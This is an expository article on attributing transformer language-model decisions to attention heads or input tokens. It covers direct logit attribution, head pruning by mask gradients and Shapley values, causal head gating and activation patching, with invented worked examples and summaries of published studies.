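# Attributing a transformer's decisions to attention heads or to input tokens

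## Heads, tokens and the meaning of attribution

A transformer language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Attribution means dividing the credit for one such output among parts of the model, in particular its attention heads, or among parts of the input text. Attention heads are the units that carry information from one place in the text to another. An engineer who wants to know why a model completed "Rome is in" with "Italy" may want a list of the heads or words that led to that answer. Each head or word is given a number called an attribution score.

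The two kinds of list come from different research communities. Token scores grew out of explainable AI, which began largely with image classifiers. Head scores belong to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer networks into algorithms that people can follow. How far the two can be compared depends on what each score measures, and explaining that requires describing how a transformer works.

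### Inside a transformer

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector at each position then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads working in parallel, followed by a feed-forward network (often called an MLP) that processes each position separately. The heads and the MLP add their outputs to the vector at each position, and this running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself and from which later layers read what earlier layers wrote.

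Only attention heads move information between positions. Take one head at position $i$, and let $x_j$ be the residual stream at position $j$ as it enters the layer. The head computes a query $q_i = x_i W_Q$ for its own position and a key $k_j = x_j W_K$ for each position up to and including its own, where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are matrices learned in training. It compares the query with every key and turns the results into attention weights:

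$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k})}$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of a key vector. This function, the softmax, makes all the weights positive and makes them add up to 1, so a head that gives more weight to one position must give less to the others. The head then gathers information in those proportions:

$$\text{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O$$

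The product $x_j W_V$ is the value vector of position $j$, and $W_O$ is the output projection, which converts the result into a form the head can add to the stream. Queries and keys determine where the head reads, and values and the output projection determine what it copies from there.

After the last layer the model takes the residual stream at the final position and compares it with a vector $u_w$ for each word $w$ in its vocabulary. The result is the word's logit, a raw score that a last softmax converts into a probability. Since the stream is a sum of everything the components wrote, the logit is a sum too, with one term for each head, one for each feed-forward network and one for the final token's own starting vector. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out this decomposition and call a component's term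 its direct logit attribution. They also split a head's term by source position, so that one head reading from one position gets the number

$$c_{h,j} = a^h_{nj}\, x_j W^h_V W^h_O \cdot u_w$$

where $n$ is the final position. The formula leaves out a normalisation step, which causes trouble further on.

### One problem, two kinds of unit

Suppose we want to score $N$ units, either heads or tokens. Let $v$ be a list of $N$ zeros and ones, and let $f(v)$ be the model's output when we ablate every unit whose entry in $v$ is 0. Ablating a unit means removing its contribution, either by deleting the unit or by overwriting it with zeros, an average, or a value from another input. An attribution score for unit $i$ summarizes how $f$ depends on $v_i$.

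Existing work uses this notation for both inputs and model components. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) applies it to a text that a model draws on when it writes a response. Zeros mark the passages to leave out, and $f(v)$ is the probability of the original response without them. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Mądry, 2024) applies it to the model's components. In both cases the researcher chooses which units to score, such as documents, sentences or words in a text, or attention blocks, heads or single parameters in a transformer.

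The simplest summary of $f$ is leave-one-out: run the model intact, run it again with unit $i$ ablated, and subtract. A second approach ablates many random sets of units and fits a linear surrogate,

$$f(v) \approx b + w_1 v_1 + \dots + w_N v_N,$$

whose weights $w_i$ serve as the scores. Both of the 2024 works do this. A cheaper option is to estimate the effects from gradients, the slopes of the output with respect to each unit, without performing the ablations at all.

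Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that methods for scoring input features, training examples and model components share the same techniques (perturbation, gradients and linear approximation) and differ mainly in what they score. They compare covering up image regions with patching internal activations, and gradient scores for inputs with gradient scores for components. They also discuss the opposing view, that the fields have different aims and do well separately.

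The same technique can attribute a decision to heads or to tokens, but the scores don't mean the same thing. Defining $f(v)$ requires choosing an output, a set of units and an ablation, and changing any of these gives a different function. A score of 3 for a head and a score of 3 for a token therefore measure responses to different perturbations. A head is also present for every input, so its scores can be averaged over thousands of prompts, whereas a token at a given position belongs to one text.

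### Direct effect, total effect and the stated intervention

Ablating a head removes its own contribution to the logit and alters the residual stream that every later layer reads, so those layers may write something different. The total effect is the whole change in the output, including the effect of any changes in later layers. The direct effect includes only what the head writes straight to the output. *Successor Heads* (2023), a study of heads that map items such as "Monday" to the next in the series, describes how to measure both. The direct effect is measured by running the model normally, then subtracting the head's output from the residual stream at the very end and adding the replacement. The total effect is measured by making the replacement at the head itself and running the rest of the model from there.

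A layer's direct contribution to the output and the effect of ablating it can differ greatly. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) measured both for whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter model completing factual statements. For most prompts and layers, ablation did less damage than the loss of the direct contribution alone would have done, even though ablation can also disrupt later layers. This happened because later layers changed their outputs in ways that offset the loss.

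*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) defines a direct effect as the response to a change in one variable while the variables in between stay fixed, and shows that the effect can depend on the values at which they are fixed. Suppose a patient takes aspirin only when given a certain drug, and the drug works only alongside aspirin. The drug has no direct effect if aspirin is held at the level the patient takes without the drug, which is none, but it does have one if aspirin is held at a normal dose. This choice would make no difference in a linear system, but a transformer is not linear. A head's direct effect is usually defined as in the first case, with the outputs of later layers held at their values from the original run.

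A token at an earlier position has no direct effect in this strict sense, because the output is read from the final position and only attention heads can move information there. Token scores must therefore be either total effects or effects computed with part of the model frozen.

The choice of replacement for a head's output matters as much as the choice of route. Shah and colleagues warn that setting a component to zero pushes the rest of the network into states it does not normally enter, so the score measures the response to those states rather than the effect of simply removing the component. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, ask researchers to state the exact quantity they are estimating and the class of interventions behind it. On their account, ablating a circuit (a subset of components said to carry out one behaviour)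 establishes an effect for the chosen ablation, but does not yet show that the behaviour is located there and nowhere else. A claim about "the causal effect of head 7" is therefore incomplete without details of what replaced the head's output, which prompts were used and which output was measured.

### A worked example

An invented model has one layer, two heads, and no feed-forward network, normalisation or information about word order. It reads the tokens "Rome", "is" and "in", and the output of interest is the logit for "Italy". Each cell below is a head's attention weight on a token multiplied by what the token's value vector, after the output projection, would add to the "Italy" logit if that weight were 1.

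| | "Rome" | "is" | "in" | Head score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.7 × 4.0 = 2.8 | 0.1 × 0.0 = 0.0 | 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.2 | **3.0** |
| Head B | 0.5 × 2.0 = 1.0 | 0.3 × (−1.0) = −0.3 | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 | **0.8** |
| No head (direct path) | – | – | 0.2 | **0.2** |
| Token score | **3.8** | **−0.3** | **0.5** | **4.0** |

The last row shows what the final token's own vector adds to the logit without passing through any head. Summing each row gives the head scores, and summing each column gives the token scores. Each set of scores sums to the full logit of 4.0, so here the head scores and the token scores are two summaries of the same table.

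The table depends on holding the attention weights fixed. Elhage and colleagues describe this as running the model twice, recording the attention weights the first time and reusing them the second. With the attention weights fixed, the logits of a one-layer attention-only model are a linear function of the tokens.

Zeroing head A's output lowers the logit from 4.0 to 1.0, a drop of 3.0, which is exactly the head's score. Zeroing only head B's output lowers the logit by 0.8, and zeroing both lowers it by 3.8. The row sums exactly predict the drop for every combination because the heads work in parallel and nothing comes after them.

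The columns are much less accurate. The table predicts that deleting "is" from the text will raise the logit by 0.3, but the logit actually rises by 1.1, to 5.1. This is because the softmax redistributes the weight that "is" used to receive. Head A's weights on "Rome" and "in" go from 0.7 and 0.2 to about 0.78 and 0.22, and head B's go from 0.5 and 0.2 to about 0.71 and 0.29. Most of the rise comes from the added weight on "Rome", which the column for "is" doesn't show. For deleting "Rome", the table overestimates the change instead, predicting a drop of 3.8 when the real drop is 3.5.

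| Score for | Weights frozen | Leave-one-out deletion | Linear surrogate over deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Rome" | 3.8 | 3.53 | 3.47 |
| "is" | −0.3 | −1.10 | −1.17 |

The surrogate here is fitted to all four ways of keeping or deleting "Rome" and "is", with "in" always kept because deleting it would move the prediction to a different position. All three columns are correct. Zeroing the value vector of "is" without changing the attention weights raises the logit by 0.3, while deleting the word is a different intervention and raises it by 1.1.

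### Why real models do not have one table

Suppose the example has a second layer with a single head, C, which attends to the final position, "in", picks up information that head A fetched there from "Rome", and adds 0.6 to the logit. If we assign the 0.6 to the position C reads, it goes in the column for "in", although the information came from "Rome". We could instead assign it to C, the head that wrote it to the output, but C would have had nothing to pass on without A. Even with all attention weights frozen, ablating A now lowers the logit by 3.6, ablating C lowers it by 0.6, and ablating both lowers it by 3.6, so the separate effects add up to more than the joint one.

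Every path from the text to the logit starts at one token, but in a deep model it may run through several heads. Summing over paths by token therefore counts each path once, while summing by head counts some paths more than once. Counting only the heads' direct effects avoids this double counting, but attributes none of the 0.6 to A.

Heads also influence where later heads attend. Elhage and colleagues found a clear case in a small two-layer model, where "induction heads" search for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. They can do this because a first-layer head writes into each position which token precedes it, and the induction heads compute their keys from that information. The first-layer head is essential, but its influence travels through the induction heads' attention weights, so an attribution that holds those weights fixed leaves out this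 contribution.

Normalisation also breaks the sum. Real transformers rescale the residual stream before each layer and before computing the logits, roughly by dividing the vector by its own length. Suppose one head writes (3, 0), another writes (0, 4), and the logit is the first coordinate after rescaling. The combined vector has length 5, so the logit is 3/5 = 0.6, and the second head contributes none of it directly. Removing that head reduces the length to 3 and raises the logit to 1.0, so the head had lowered the logit by 0.4 solely by changing the divisor. The common remedy is to treat the divisor as a constant, as McGrath and colleagues do when they compute direct effects.

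*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, an undated note, explains the general difficulty well. The residual stream is always the sum of what the layers wrote to it, but after an intervention it is a sum of different terms, because the feed-forward networks, normalisation and attention in every later layer may have changed their outputs.

A deep model's logit can still be split into contributions that add up to it. *DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) freezes the attention weights, normalisation divisors and feed-forward activations, then carries separate pieces of the residual stream through the remaining layers. The pieces can stand for tokens or heads, and in both cases they sum exactly to the original logit. The feed-forward networks need an extra rule because each neuron responds to all the pieces at once. DePass splits each neuron's output by a softmax over how strongly each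 piece matched that neuron, and a different rule would give different scores with the same total. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) also scores both inputs and components, using a single forward and backward pass. These decompositions add up by design, so their correct totals are not evidence that they predict the effect of an ablation.

*Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) presents a method that traces credit backwards along paths and gives scores for both components and tokens. Chen and colleagues tested it on GPT-2 small with sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Earlier intervention experiments had already identified the heads that do this job. In control sentences where no name repeats, those heads appeared among the sources of credit less often, by 30 to 70 percentage points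 in layers 2 to 6. The results for first-layer components hardly changed. These components received high credit whether or not a name was repeated, and Chen and colleagues suspect that they act like a constant added to every prompt. Scores from a single prompt could not distinguish the two groups, so the control sentences were necessary.

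## Scoring heads by masking and pruning

Many head scores come from work on pruning, which deletes parts of a trained model to make it smaller and faster. Pruning needs a ranking of heads from least to most important, and the usual way to get one is to attach a mask variable to each head. The mask variable $\xi_h$ is a number that multiplies the output of head $h$ before it joins the residual stream, so that at position $i$ an attention layer adds

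$$\sum_h \xi_h\, \text{head}_{h,i}$$

When every $\xi_h$ is 1, the model runs as usual. Setting one to 0 removes that head's output and changes nothing else in the layer. The masks are therefore the list $v$ from the previous section, with zero as the replacement value. *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (2026) places the mask after the head's attention-weighted sum of values and before the output projection, so the head's queries, keys and values are unchanged.

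### Two scores from one mask

The first score is the change in loss when the mask goes to 0. The loss $L$ is the negative log-probability that the model gives to the correct text, and the score averages the change over a dataset:

$$\Delta_h = \mathbb{E}_x\big[L(x;\, \xi_h = 0) - L(x;\, \xi_h = 1)\big]$$

A positive $\Delta_h$ means the model does worse without the head. Computing $\Delta_h$ for every head takes one pass over the data per head, which is slow for a model with several hundred heads.

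The second score replaces all those passes with a gradient. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, defined the importance of a head as the expected size of the slope of the loss with respect to its mask:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x \left| \frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \xi_h} \right| = \mathbb{E}_x \left| \text{head}_h(x) \cdot \frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial\, \text{head}_h(x)} \right|$$

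The second form follows from the chain rule, because the mask scales the head's output. One forward and one backward pass per example give the slope for every head. If the loss were linear in $\xi_h$, removing the head would change the loss by the negative of this slope.

The absolute value in $I_h$ keeps examples with opposite effects from cancelling, which Michel and colleagues found crucial. If removing a head raises the loss by 2 on one example and lowers it by 2 on another, the average change is 0, but the average absolute change is 2. The absolute value also discards the sign, so a head that does a lot of harm and a head that does a lot of good both get a high $I_h$.

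The slope can also be a poor estimate of the effect of removing a head entirely. In the one-layer model of the previous section, "Italy" had a logit of 4.0, of which head A supplied 3.0 and head B 0.8. If the only other candidate has a logit of 0, the model gives "Italy" a probability of about 0.98. The loss is then 0.018, and the loss curve is nearly flat at that point.

| Removed | Loss rise predicted by the slope | Actual loss rise |
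|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.054 | 0.295 |
| Head B | 0.014 | 0.022 |
| Both | 0.068 | 0.580 |

The slope ranks the two heads correctly but underestimates A's effect more than fivefold. In the last row, removing both heads raises the loss by almost twice the sum of the increases from the two single removals (0.317), even though the heads' contributions to the logit add up exactly. The curvature of the loss is enough to cause this, without any interaction between the heads.

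### Greedy pruning

A model with 144 heads has $2^{144}$ possible sets of heads to delete, so nobody can test them all. Greedy pruning makes one locally best choice after another:

1. Set every mask to 1 and score each head on a sample of data from the task.
2. Set the mask of the lowest-scoring head to 0.
3. Score the remaining heads again, in the model as it now stands.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until performance on held-out data drops below a chosen limit.

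A version that takes less computation skips step 3, ranking the heads once and deleting from the bottom of the list. *Prune, Update and Trim* (2026) is a compromise that removes a batch of heads between scorings, because rescoring after every removal takes too much computation. In many recent models, several query heads share one set of keys and values. The method removes each such group as a whole, so it scores groups rather than single heads.

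### The experiments of 2019

Michel and colleagues studied two models. The first was a large English–French translation transformer with attention within the source sentence (the encoder), within the translation (the decoder), and from the translation to the source. Each of these three kinds of attention had 6 layers of 16 heads. The second was BERT, an early transformer for classifying and labelling text, with 12 layers of 12 heads. They tested it on deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

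Removing one head at a time from the translation model caused a statistically significant change in BLEU, a score that compares a machine translation with human ones, for only 8 of the 96 encoder heads. Removing any one of four of those 8 raised the score. Removing all but the best head in a layer also did little damage for most layers. The main exception was the last layer of attention from translation to source, where this lowered BLEU by more than 13 points from a baseline of 36.

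Michel and colleagues also pruned heads across the whole model, ranking them by $I_h$ and deleting a tenth of the heads at each step. They could remove about 20% of the heads from the translation model and 40% from BERT with no noticeable loss, but performance fell sharply after that. Ranking by $I_h$ was faster and worked better than ranking by the measured effect of removing each head alone.

In the same year Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, removed far more. Instead of ranking heads, they let training choose which to switch off. Each head in the encoder of a translation model got a gate $g_h$ between 0 and 1, and they trained the model further on

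$$L_{\text{translation}} + \lambda \sum_h P(g_h \neq 0)$$

The second term penalizes open heads. The number of open heads has no usable gradient, so the gates are random during training and the term penalizes each gate's probability of being open. Nearly every gate ended up fully open or fully closed. A larger $\lambda$ closes more gates.

For English–Russian translation of news and similar text, this method removed 38 of the 48 encoder heads and lowered BLEU by 0.15. On film subtitles, removing 44 of the 48 lowered BLEU by 0.25. Most of the remaining heads had a recognisable function, such as attending to the neighbouring word or linking a verb to its subject.

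These numbers do not show that the original model relied on only 10 heads, because the encoder's weights kept changing while the gates closed. Voita and colleagues saw surviving heads take on functions of deleted ones. For example, heads that had tracked neighbouring words began to track grammatical relations as well. The English–Russian model lost almost nothing with about a fifth of its encoder heads left, whereas the translation model of Michel and colleagues, which had no further training, fell from 36 BLEU to around 30 with a fifth left. This is only a rough guide to how much further training helped, since the models differ in size and language. For attribution, pruning without further training is the relevant case because it tests the model that produced the output.

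### Single removals do not add up

Deleting four fifths of the encoder's attention heads in the English–French model lowered BLEU by about 6 points, even though most of the 96 changes from removing a single head were tiny and slightly positive. Those changes sum to a gain of about 2.5 points, so if the effects were additive, deleting every head in the encoder would have improved the translations.

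Removing a single head tests whether the model needs that head when all the others are present. Michel and colleagues make the same qualification, calling most heads redundant "given the rest of the model". A head that contributes to the model's output can therefore still score low, because another head may take over its role once it is removed. The section on redundancy examines this possibility.

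Recent models that write out their reasoning tolerate even less joint pruning. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, pruned heads from four models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and measured their accuracy on school mathematics problems. Accuracy stayed near normal at first, then fell steeply, halving by the time 12 to 15% of the heads were gone. For the smallest reasoning model, that was 40 of 336 heads.

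Some heads in these models may also matter a great deal on their own. Ablating one high-scoring head cut that same model's accuracy from 60.4% to 2.6%. Mishra rightly treats this result as preliminary. The comparison used only three randomly chosen heads, and in a 7-billion-parameter model, ablating just one of the random heads lowered accuracy by 45 points.

### Stale scores and recomputation

A one-off ranking fails when one head's value depends on whether another is present. In a hypothetical model, heads A and B supply the same fact. The loss rises by 2.0 if both are missing and not at all if either remains. Removing head C, which does something separate, raises the loss by 0.3.

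| Head | Loss rise if removed first | Loss rise if removed after A | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0 | – | 1.0 |
| B | 0.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Suppose we want to delete two heads. The one-off ranking puts A and B at the bottom, so we delete both and the loss rises by 2.0. If we instead rescore after deleting A, B's score rises to 2.0 and C now has the lowest score, so we delete C and the loss rises by only 0.3.

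In a real model a removal also changes the gradients from which many scores are computed. Guo and Sheridan (2026), in *Greedy-Gnorm*, removed a single head and found that gradients changed in other layers as well as in the head's own. Their pruning method therefore recomputes all scores after every removal. The score itself differs from $I_h$. They take the gradient of the size of the model's output with respect to the head's query, key and value matrices, measure the length of each of the three gradients, and multiply the lengths:

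$$S_h = \lVert G^h_Q \rVert \cdot \lVert G^h_K \rVert \cdot \lVert G^h_V \rVert$$

On a financial sentiment task, BERT's accuracy fell from 96.8% with all its heads to 90.1% with about a fifth of them. Deleting the highest-scoring heads first made accuracy collapse quickly, so the scores do carry some information about which heads matter for the task.

It is harder to tell how much of the success comes from recomputing the scores, because the static method that Guo and Sheridan compare with also uses a different score, ranking heads by how widely they spread their attention. Computing their own score once, without updates, would have separated the two effects. Recomputation also takes a lot of compute, since every deleted head requires a new backward pass over the sample. And it considers only one deletion at a time, so it will keep a pair of heads that could safely be removed together but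 not separately.

### Shapley values: averaging over orders

Recomputed scores depend on the order of removal. In the invented model, B is worth nothing before A goes and 2.0 afterwards. The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, deals with this by averaging over every possible order. Start with all heads masked and switch them on one by one in some order $\pi$. Let $S_{\pi,h}$ be the set of heads already on when the turn of head $h$ comes, and let $V$ be the model's performance with a given set of heads. Then

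$$\varphi_h = \frac{1}{N!} \sum_{\pi} \Big[ V(S_{\pi,h} \cup \{h\}) - V(S_{\pi,h}) \Big]$$

Switching heads off in the reverse order gives the same differences. A comes before B in half of the orders and gets credit for the full 2.0. In the other half it gets no credit, so its Shapley value is 1.0. The three heads' Shapley values add up to 2.3, the difference between having all three heads on and having none on.

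This division of credit is fair, but it can mislead someone who wants to know what a particular removal will do. Head C has the lowest Shapley value, yet deleting A first would not increase the loss. Each removal of A or B changes the loss by either 0 or 2.0, never by 1.0.

Computing exact Shapley values requires measuring the model's performance with all $2^N$ sets of heads, so in practice researchers estimate them by sampling. Held and Yang (2022), in *Shapley Head Pruning*, did this for the 144 heads of XLM-R, a multilingual model, with two shortcuts. In each sampled order of removing heads, they skipped the steps at which fewer than half of the heads remained, and they stopped sampling a head once they were fairly confident that it did no harm. The first shortcut biases the average towards a head's effect in a nearly complete model, so the results are not strictly Shapley values.

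These scores can be positive or negative, unlike $I_h$, and Held and Yang used them to find heads that lower performance. Deleting the 4 to 9 heads per language with reliably negative values raised accuracy on a sentence-reasoning task by an average of 1.6 points over 15 languages. Deleting the same number of heads chosen by the mask gradient left performance roughly unchanged. One head in the sixth layer had a positive value for Swahili and a strongly negative one for all 14 other languages. The estimates took about a hundred times as much computation as the gradient scores and ran for several days on one graphics processor.

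In *CoKV*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied a similar approach to Llama-3-8B, whose heads share keys and values in groups of four. They split the groups at random into two sets, masked each set in turn, and compared the model's performance. Each comparison updates the estimate for every group in a set, whereas an ordinary Shapley sample updates the estimate for only one. They also sampled only four set sizes.

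On a question-answering task that requires combining several documents, the intact model scored 45.2. Masking the 16 groups with the highest values lowered the score to 10.2, while masking the 16 with the lowest values raised it to 49.3. The ranking was also informative for larger sets. Masking the lowest-ranked 128 of the 256 groups gave a score of 35.4, compared with 10.6 for a random 128. This is good evidence that values from joint masking can predict the effects of joint masking. However, masked groups could still read the few most recent tokens, so the values measure only how much the task needs a group's access to distant text.

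### Causal head gating

Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, also judge heads in combination, but use optimisation instead of sampling. They multiply each head's output by a soft gate $G_h$ between 0 and 1, and use gradient descent to adjust the gates so that the correct text becomes as likely as possible. The model's weights stay frozen, which is the main difference from the gates of Voita and colleagues. Because there is only one number to learn per head, fitting takes minutes even for models with billions of parameters.

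A gate that ends up near 1 is ambiguous. The head may be essential, or it may make no difference, in which case nothing pushed the gate away from where it began. Nam and colleagues resolve this by adding a small pressure on all gates:

$$\mathcal{L}(G) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x; G) \;-\; \lambda \sum_h \sigma^{-1}(G_h)$$

The function $\sigma^{-1}$ increases as a gate goes from 0 to 1, so a positive $\lambda$ pushes gates open and a negative $\lambda$ pushes them shut. Clipping keeps the $\lambda$ term too weak to outweigh the task objective. The procedure first fits the gates with $\lambda = 0$, then continues from that result twice, once with $\lambda > 0$ to produce gates $G^+$ and once with $\lambda < 0$ to produce gates $G^-$. If a head doesn't matter to the task, its gate opens in $G^+$ and closes in $G^-$, while the gates of heads that matter are less affected by the sign of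 $\lambda$.

| Class | $G^+$ | $G^-$ | Score | Expected effect of ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | high | high | $G^-$ | performance falls |
| Interfering | low | low | $1 - G^+$ | performance rises |
| Irrelevant | high | low | $G^+ \times (1 - G^-)$ | no change |

Nam and colleagues fitted gates for four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics, syntax and commonsense tasks, repeating each fit with ten random seeds. To check the classes, they took the fitted $G^+$ gates, switched heads fully on or off in order of their scores, and recorded the probability of the correct text. This probability fell when they switched off facilitating heads, rose when they switched off interfering heads and hardly changed for irrelevant ones. They ran the check inside the gated model that had produced the scores, so it supports the classes in that setting but is weaker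 evidence about the effect of removing a head from the intact model.

For syntax and commonsense, roughly a quarter of the heads were facilitating and almost two thirds were irrelevant. For mathematics, just over half were facilitating. These proportions were very similar in all four models, but the specific heads in each category were much less stable.

| Task | Facilitating in all ten fits | Facilitating in at least one fit |
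|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 0.7–1.5% of heads | 68–73% |
| Commonsense | 3–19% | 57–75% |
| Mathematics | 18–38% | 74–81% |

The ranges cover the four models, and a head counts as facilitating when its score is at least 0.5. For syntax, most heads facilitate in at least one fit, but almost none do in every fit. Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain many overlapping sets of heads, each sufficient for the task. The invented model with heads A, B and C behaves the same way, since pressure to close gates leaves either A or B open at random. Some of the variation may be noise in the optimisation, but either way the label "irrelevant" from a single fit is weak evidence about a head, because it shows only that one particular set of heads was sufficient without it.

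Activation patching, which overwrites a head's output with its value from another input, gave some independent support for the facilitation scores. Heads that patching had singled out in one of the models scored clearly higher than the rest. For this comparison, Nam and colleagues took each head's highest score over 10 or 20 fits, to catch heads that belonged to any sufficient set.

They also used the gates to separate two abilities. A model can learn a task, such as turning singulars into plurals, from examples in the prompt or from a written instruction. A single set of gates, fitted on five other tasks to keep the first ability and remove the second, left accuracy from examples at 92% and cut accuracy from instructions from 98% to 0. Gates fitted to do the opposite cut accuracy from examples to 0, but also reduced accuracy from instructions to 21%. So the two abilities rely on partly different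 heads, and the overlap varies from task to task.

Later work also chooses heads jointly. *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (2026) applies the same two fits and three classes to confident mistakes. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) learns masks that select an exact number of heads, about 3 to 4% of the total, to patch at the same time.

### Importance on average and in one decision

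All these scores measure importance to a task, averaged over a dataset, and a different dataset gives a different ranking. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting and Exploiting Functional Specialization in Multi-Head Attention under Multi-task Learning*, trained BERT on five tasks at once and computed $I_h$ separately for each. Then they deleted the top 30% of heads for one task and tested all five. Accuracy on sorting news by topic fell from 94.5% to 80.0% when they deleted the top heads for that task, but only to between 86.5% and 92.0% when they deleted the top heads for another task. The difference nearly disappeared for closely related tasks. Deleting the top heads for a question-answering task hurt sentence reasoning almost as much as deleting the top heads for sentence reasoning itself.

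Even within one dataset, the ranking of heads depends on which tokens the loss covers. Mishra scored heads by their effect on either the final answer or the reasoning that leads up to it. The model has usually stated the answer in its reasoning and only has to copy it at the end, so the loss on the final answer is close to zero. With final-answer scoring, a single head accounted for 97% of all measured importance in one model. The two smaller models were 28 and 32 points less accurate when pruned by final-answer scores than when pruned by reasoning scores. Results for the 7-billion-parameter models varied too much between runs to show which scores work better.

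An average also hides how a head's effect is distributed. A head whose removal raises the loss by 5 on one prompt in a hundred and does nothing on the others has a $\Delta_h$ of 0.05, the same as a head whose removal raises it by 0.05 on every prompt. The two are equally good candidates for pruning, but the first is either decisive or irrelevant to a particular answer, and we can't tell which from its score. *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* reports that ablating a head occasionally causes a large jump in loss on a few examples. It uses the median to keep those examples from distorting the ranking, which discards the cases where the head mattered most.

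A head that looks important across many contexts can also have little effect on a particular prompt. *Testing the spin-bath view of self-attention* (2025) ablated such a head in GPT-2 on one difficult prompt and found almost no change in the logit difference. Ablating a head chosen only as a control made the output on that prompt significantly worse.

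## Activation patching of heads and its fast approximations

Masking a head by zeroing its output removes everything the head contributes. On a prompt about Mary and John, for example, one head may carry the information that a name was repeated, that the text is English and that another name comes next, and masking removes all three. Activation patching is more selective because it replaces the head's output with the same head's output on a second prompt that differs from the first in one chosen respect. The score then measures how much the head's response to that difference affects the model's output.

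### Patching one head

The numbers in this example are invented.

1. Run the model on the clean prompt, "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", and save the head's output. The logit difference, the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John", is 3.0.
2. Run the model on a contrasting prompt, "Mary and John went to the store; Mary gave a drink to", usually called the corrupted prompt. Here "John" is the right answer, and the logit difference is −2.0.
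3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite the head's output with the saved one. All later layers compute as usual from the altered residual stream. The logit difference is now 0.5.
4. Express the change as a share of the gap between the first two runs:

$$\frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}} = \frac{0.5 - (-2.0)}{3.0 - (-2.0)} = 0.5$$

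Repeating steps 3 and 4 for each head gives a full set of scores. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) uses the same procedure on models that process images as well as text. Raising both names' logits equally leaves the logit difference unchanged, so a head that only signals that some name comes next scores zero.

The contrasting prompt determines what the scores measure. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds the components that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian version finds those that store the prompt's language. Components that do the same thing on both prompts score zero, even if the model's output depends heavily on them.

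A high score can also come from something other than the intended difference. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) describes two controls. One uses saved outputs from a prompt that follows the same rule with different words, to test whether the heads carry the rule or just the words. The other patches the same number of randomly chosen heads.

### Restoring a clean value and corrupting a clean run

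The example above put a clean value into a corrupted run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising. This tests whether the head's clean output is sufficient to restore the behaviour. The opposite experiment, noising, runs the clean prompt but replaces the head's output with its output from the corrupted run, to test whether the clean output is necessary to maintain the behaviour.

These two experiments can lead to different conclusions about the same head. Suppose heads A and B both feed a component C, which produces the answer.

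| | Restore A alone | Corrupt A alone |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | No effect | Answer lost |
| C needs only one of them | Answer restored | No effect |

Noising finds both heads when both are needed, but misses both when either one is enough. Denoising does the reverse. Either one is enough when the heads can replace each other, as with the backup heads on the IOI task that a later section describes.

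Sufficiency also has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps: a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words. Corrupting either the head or the neuron loses the answer, but of the two, only the neuron brings it back when restored. The neuron's clean value already reflects the head's output, so restoring a late component gives little evidence about whether the model needed the earlier ones.

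### Heads as mediators

Activation patching is a form of causal mediation analysis. Changing the prompt changes a head's output, which in turn affects the answer. The head is a mediator, a variable through which a cause has part of its effect.

Let $F(x, h)$ be the logit difference on prompt $x$ when the head's output is fixed at $h$, and let $h(x)$ be the output the head would normally give. With $x$ the clean prompt and $x'$ the corrupted one, the whole effect of the change in prompt splits into two parts:

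$$F(x, h(x)) - F(x', h(x')) = \underbrace{F(x', h(x)) - F(x', h(x'))}_{\text{through the head}} + \underbrace{F(x, h(x)) - F(x', h(x))}_{\text{by other routes}}$$

Denoising measures exactly the first part. In the example, the total effect is 5.0, of which 2.5 goes through the head and 2.5 through other routes. Noising instead measures $F(x, h(x)) - F(x, h(x'))$. If corrupting the head in the clean run lowers the logit difference only from 3.0 to 2.0, noising attributes 1.0 to the head and 4.0 to other routes. The two results differ whenever the head's effect depends on what the rest of the model is doing.

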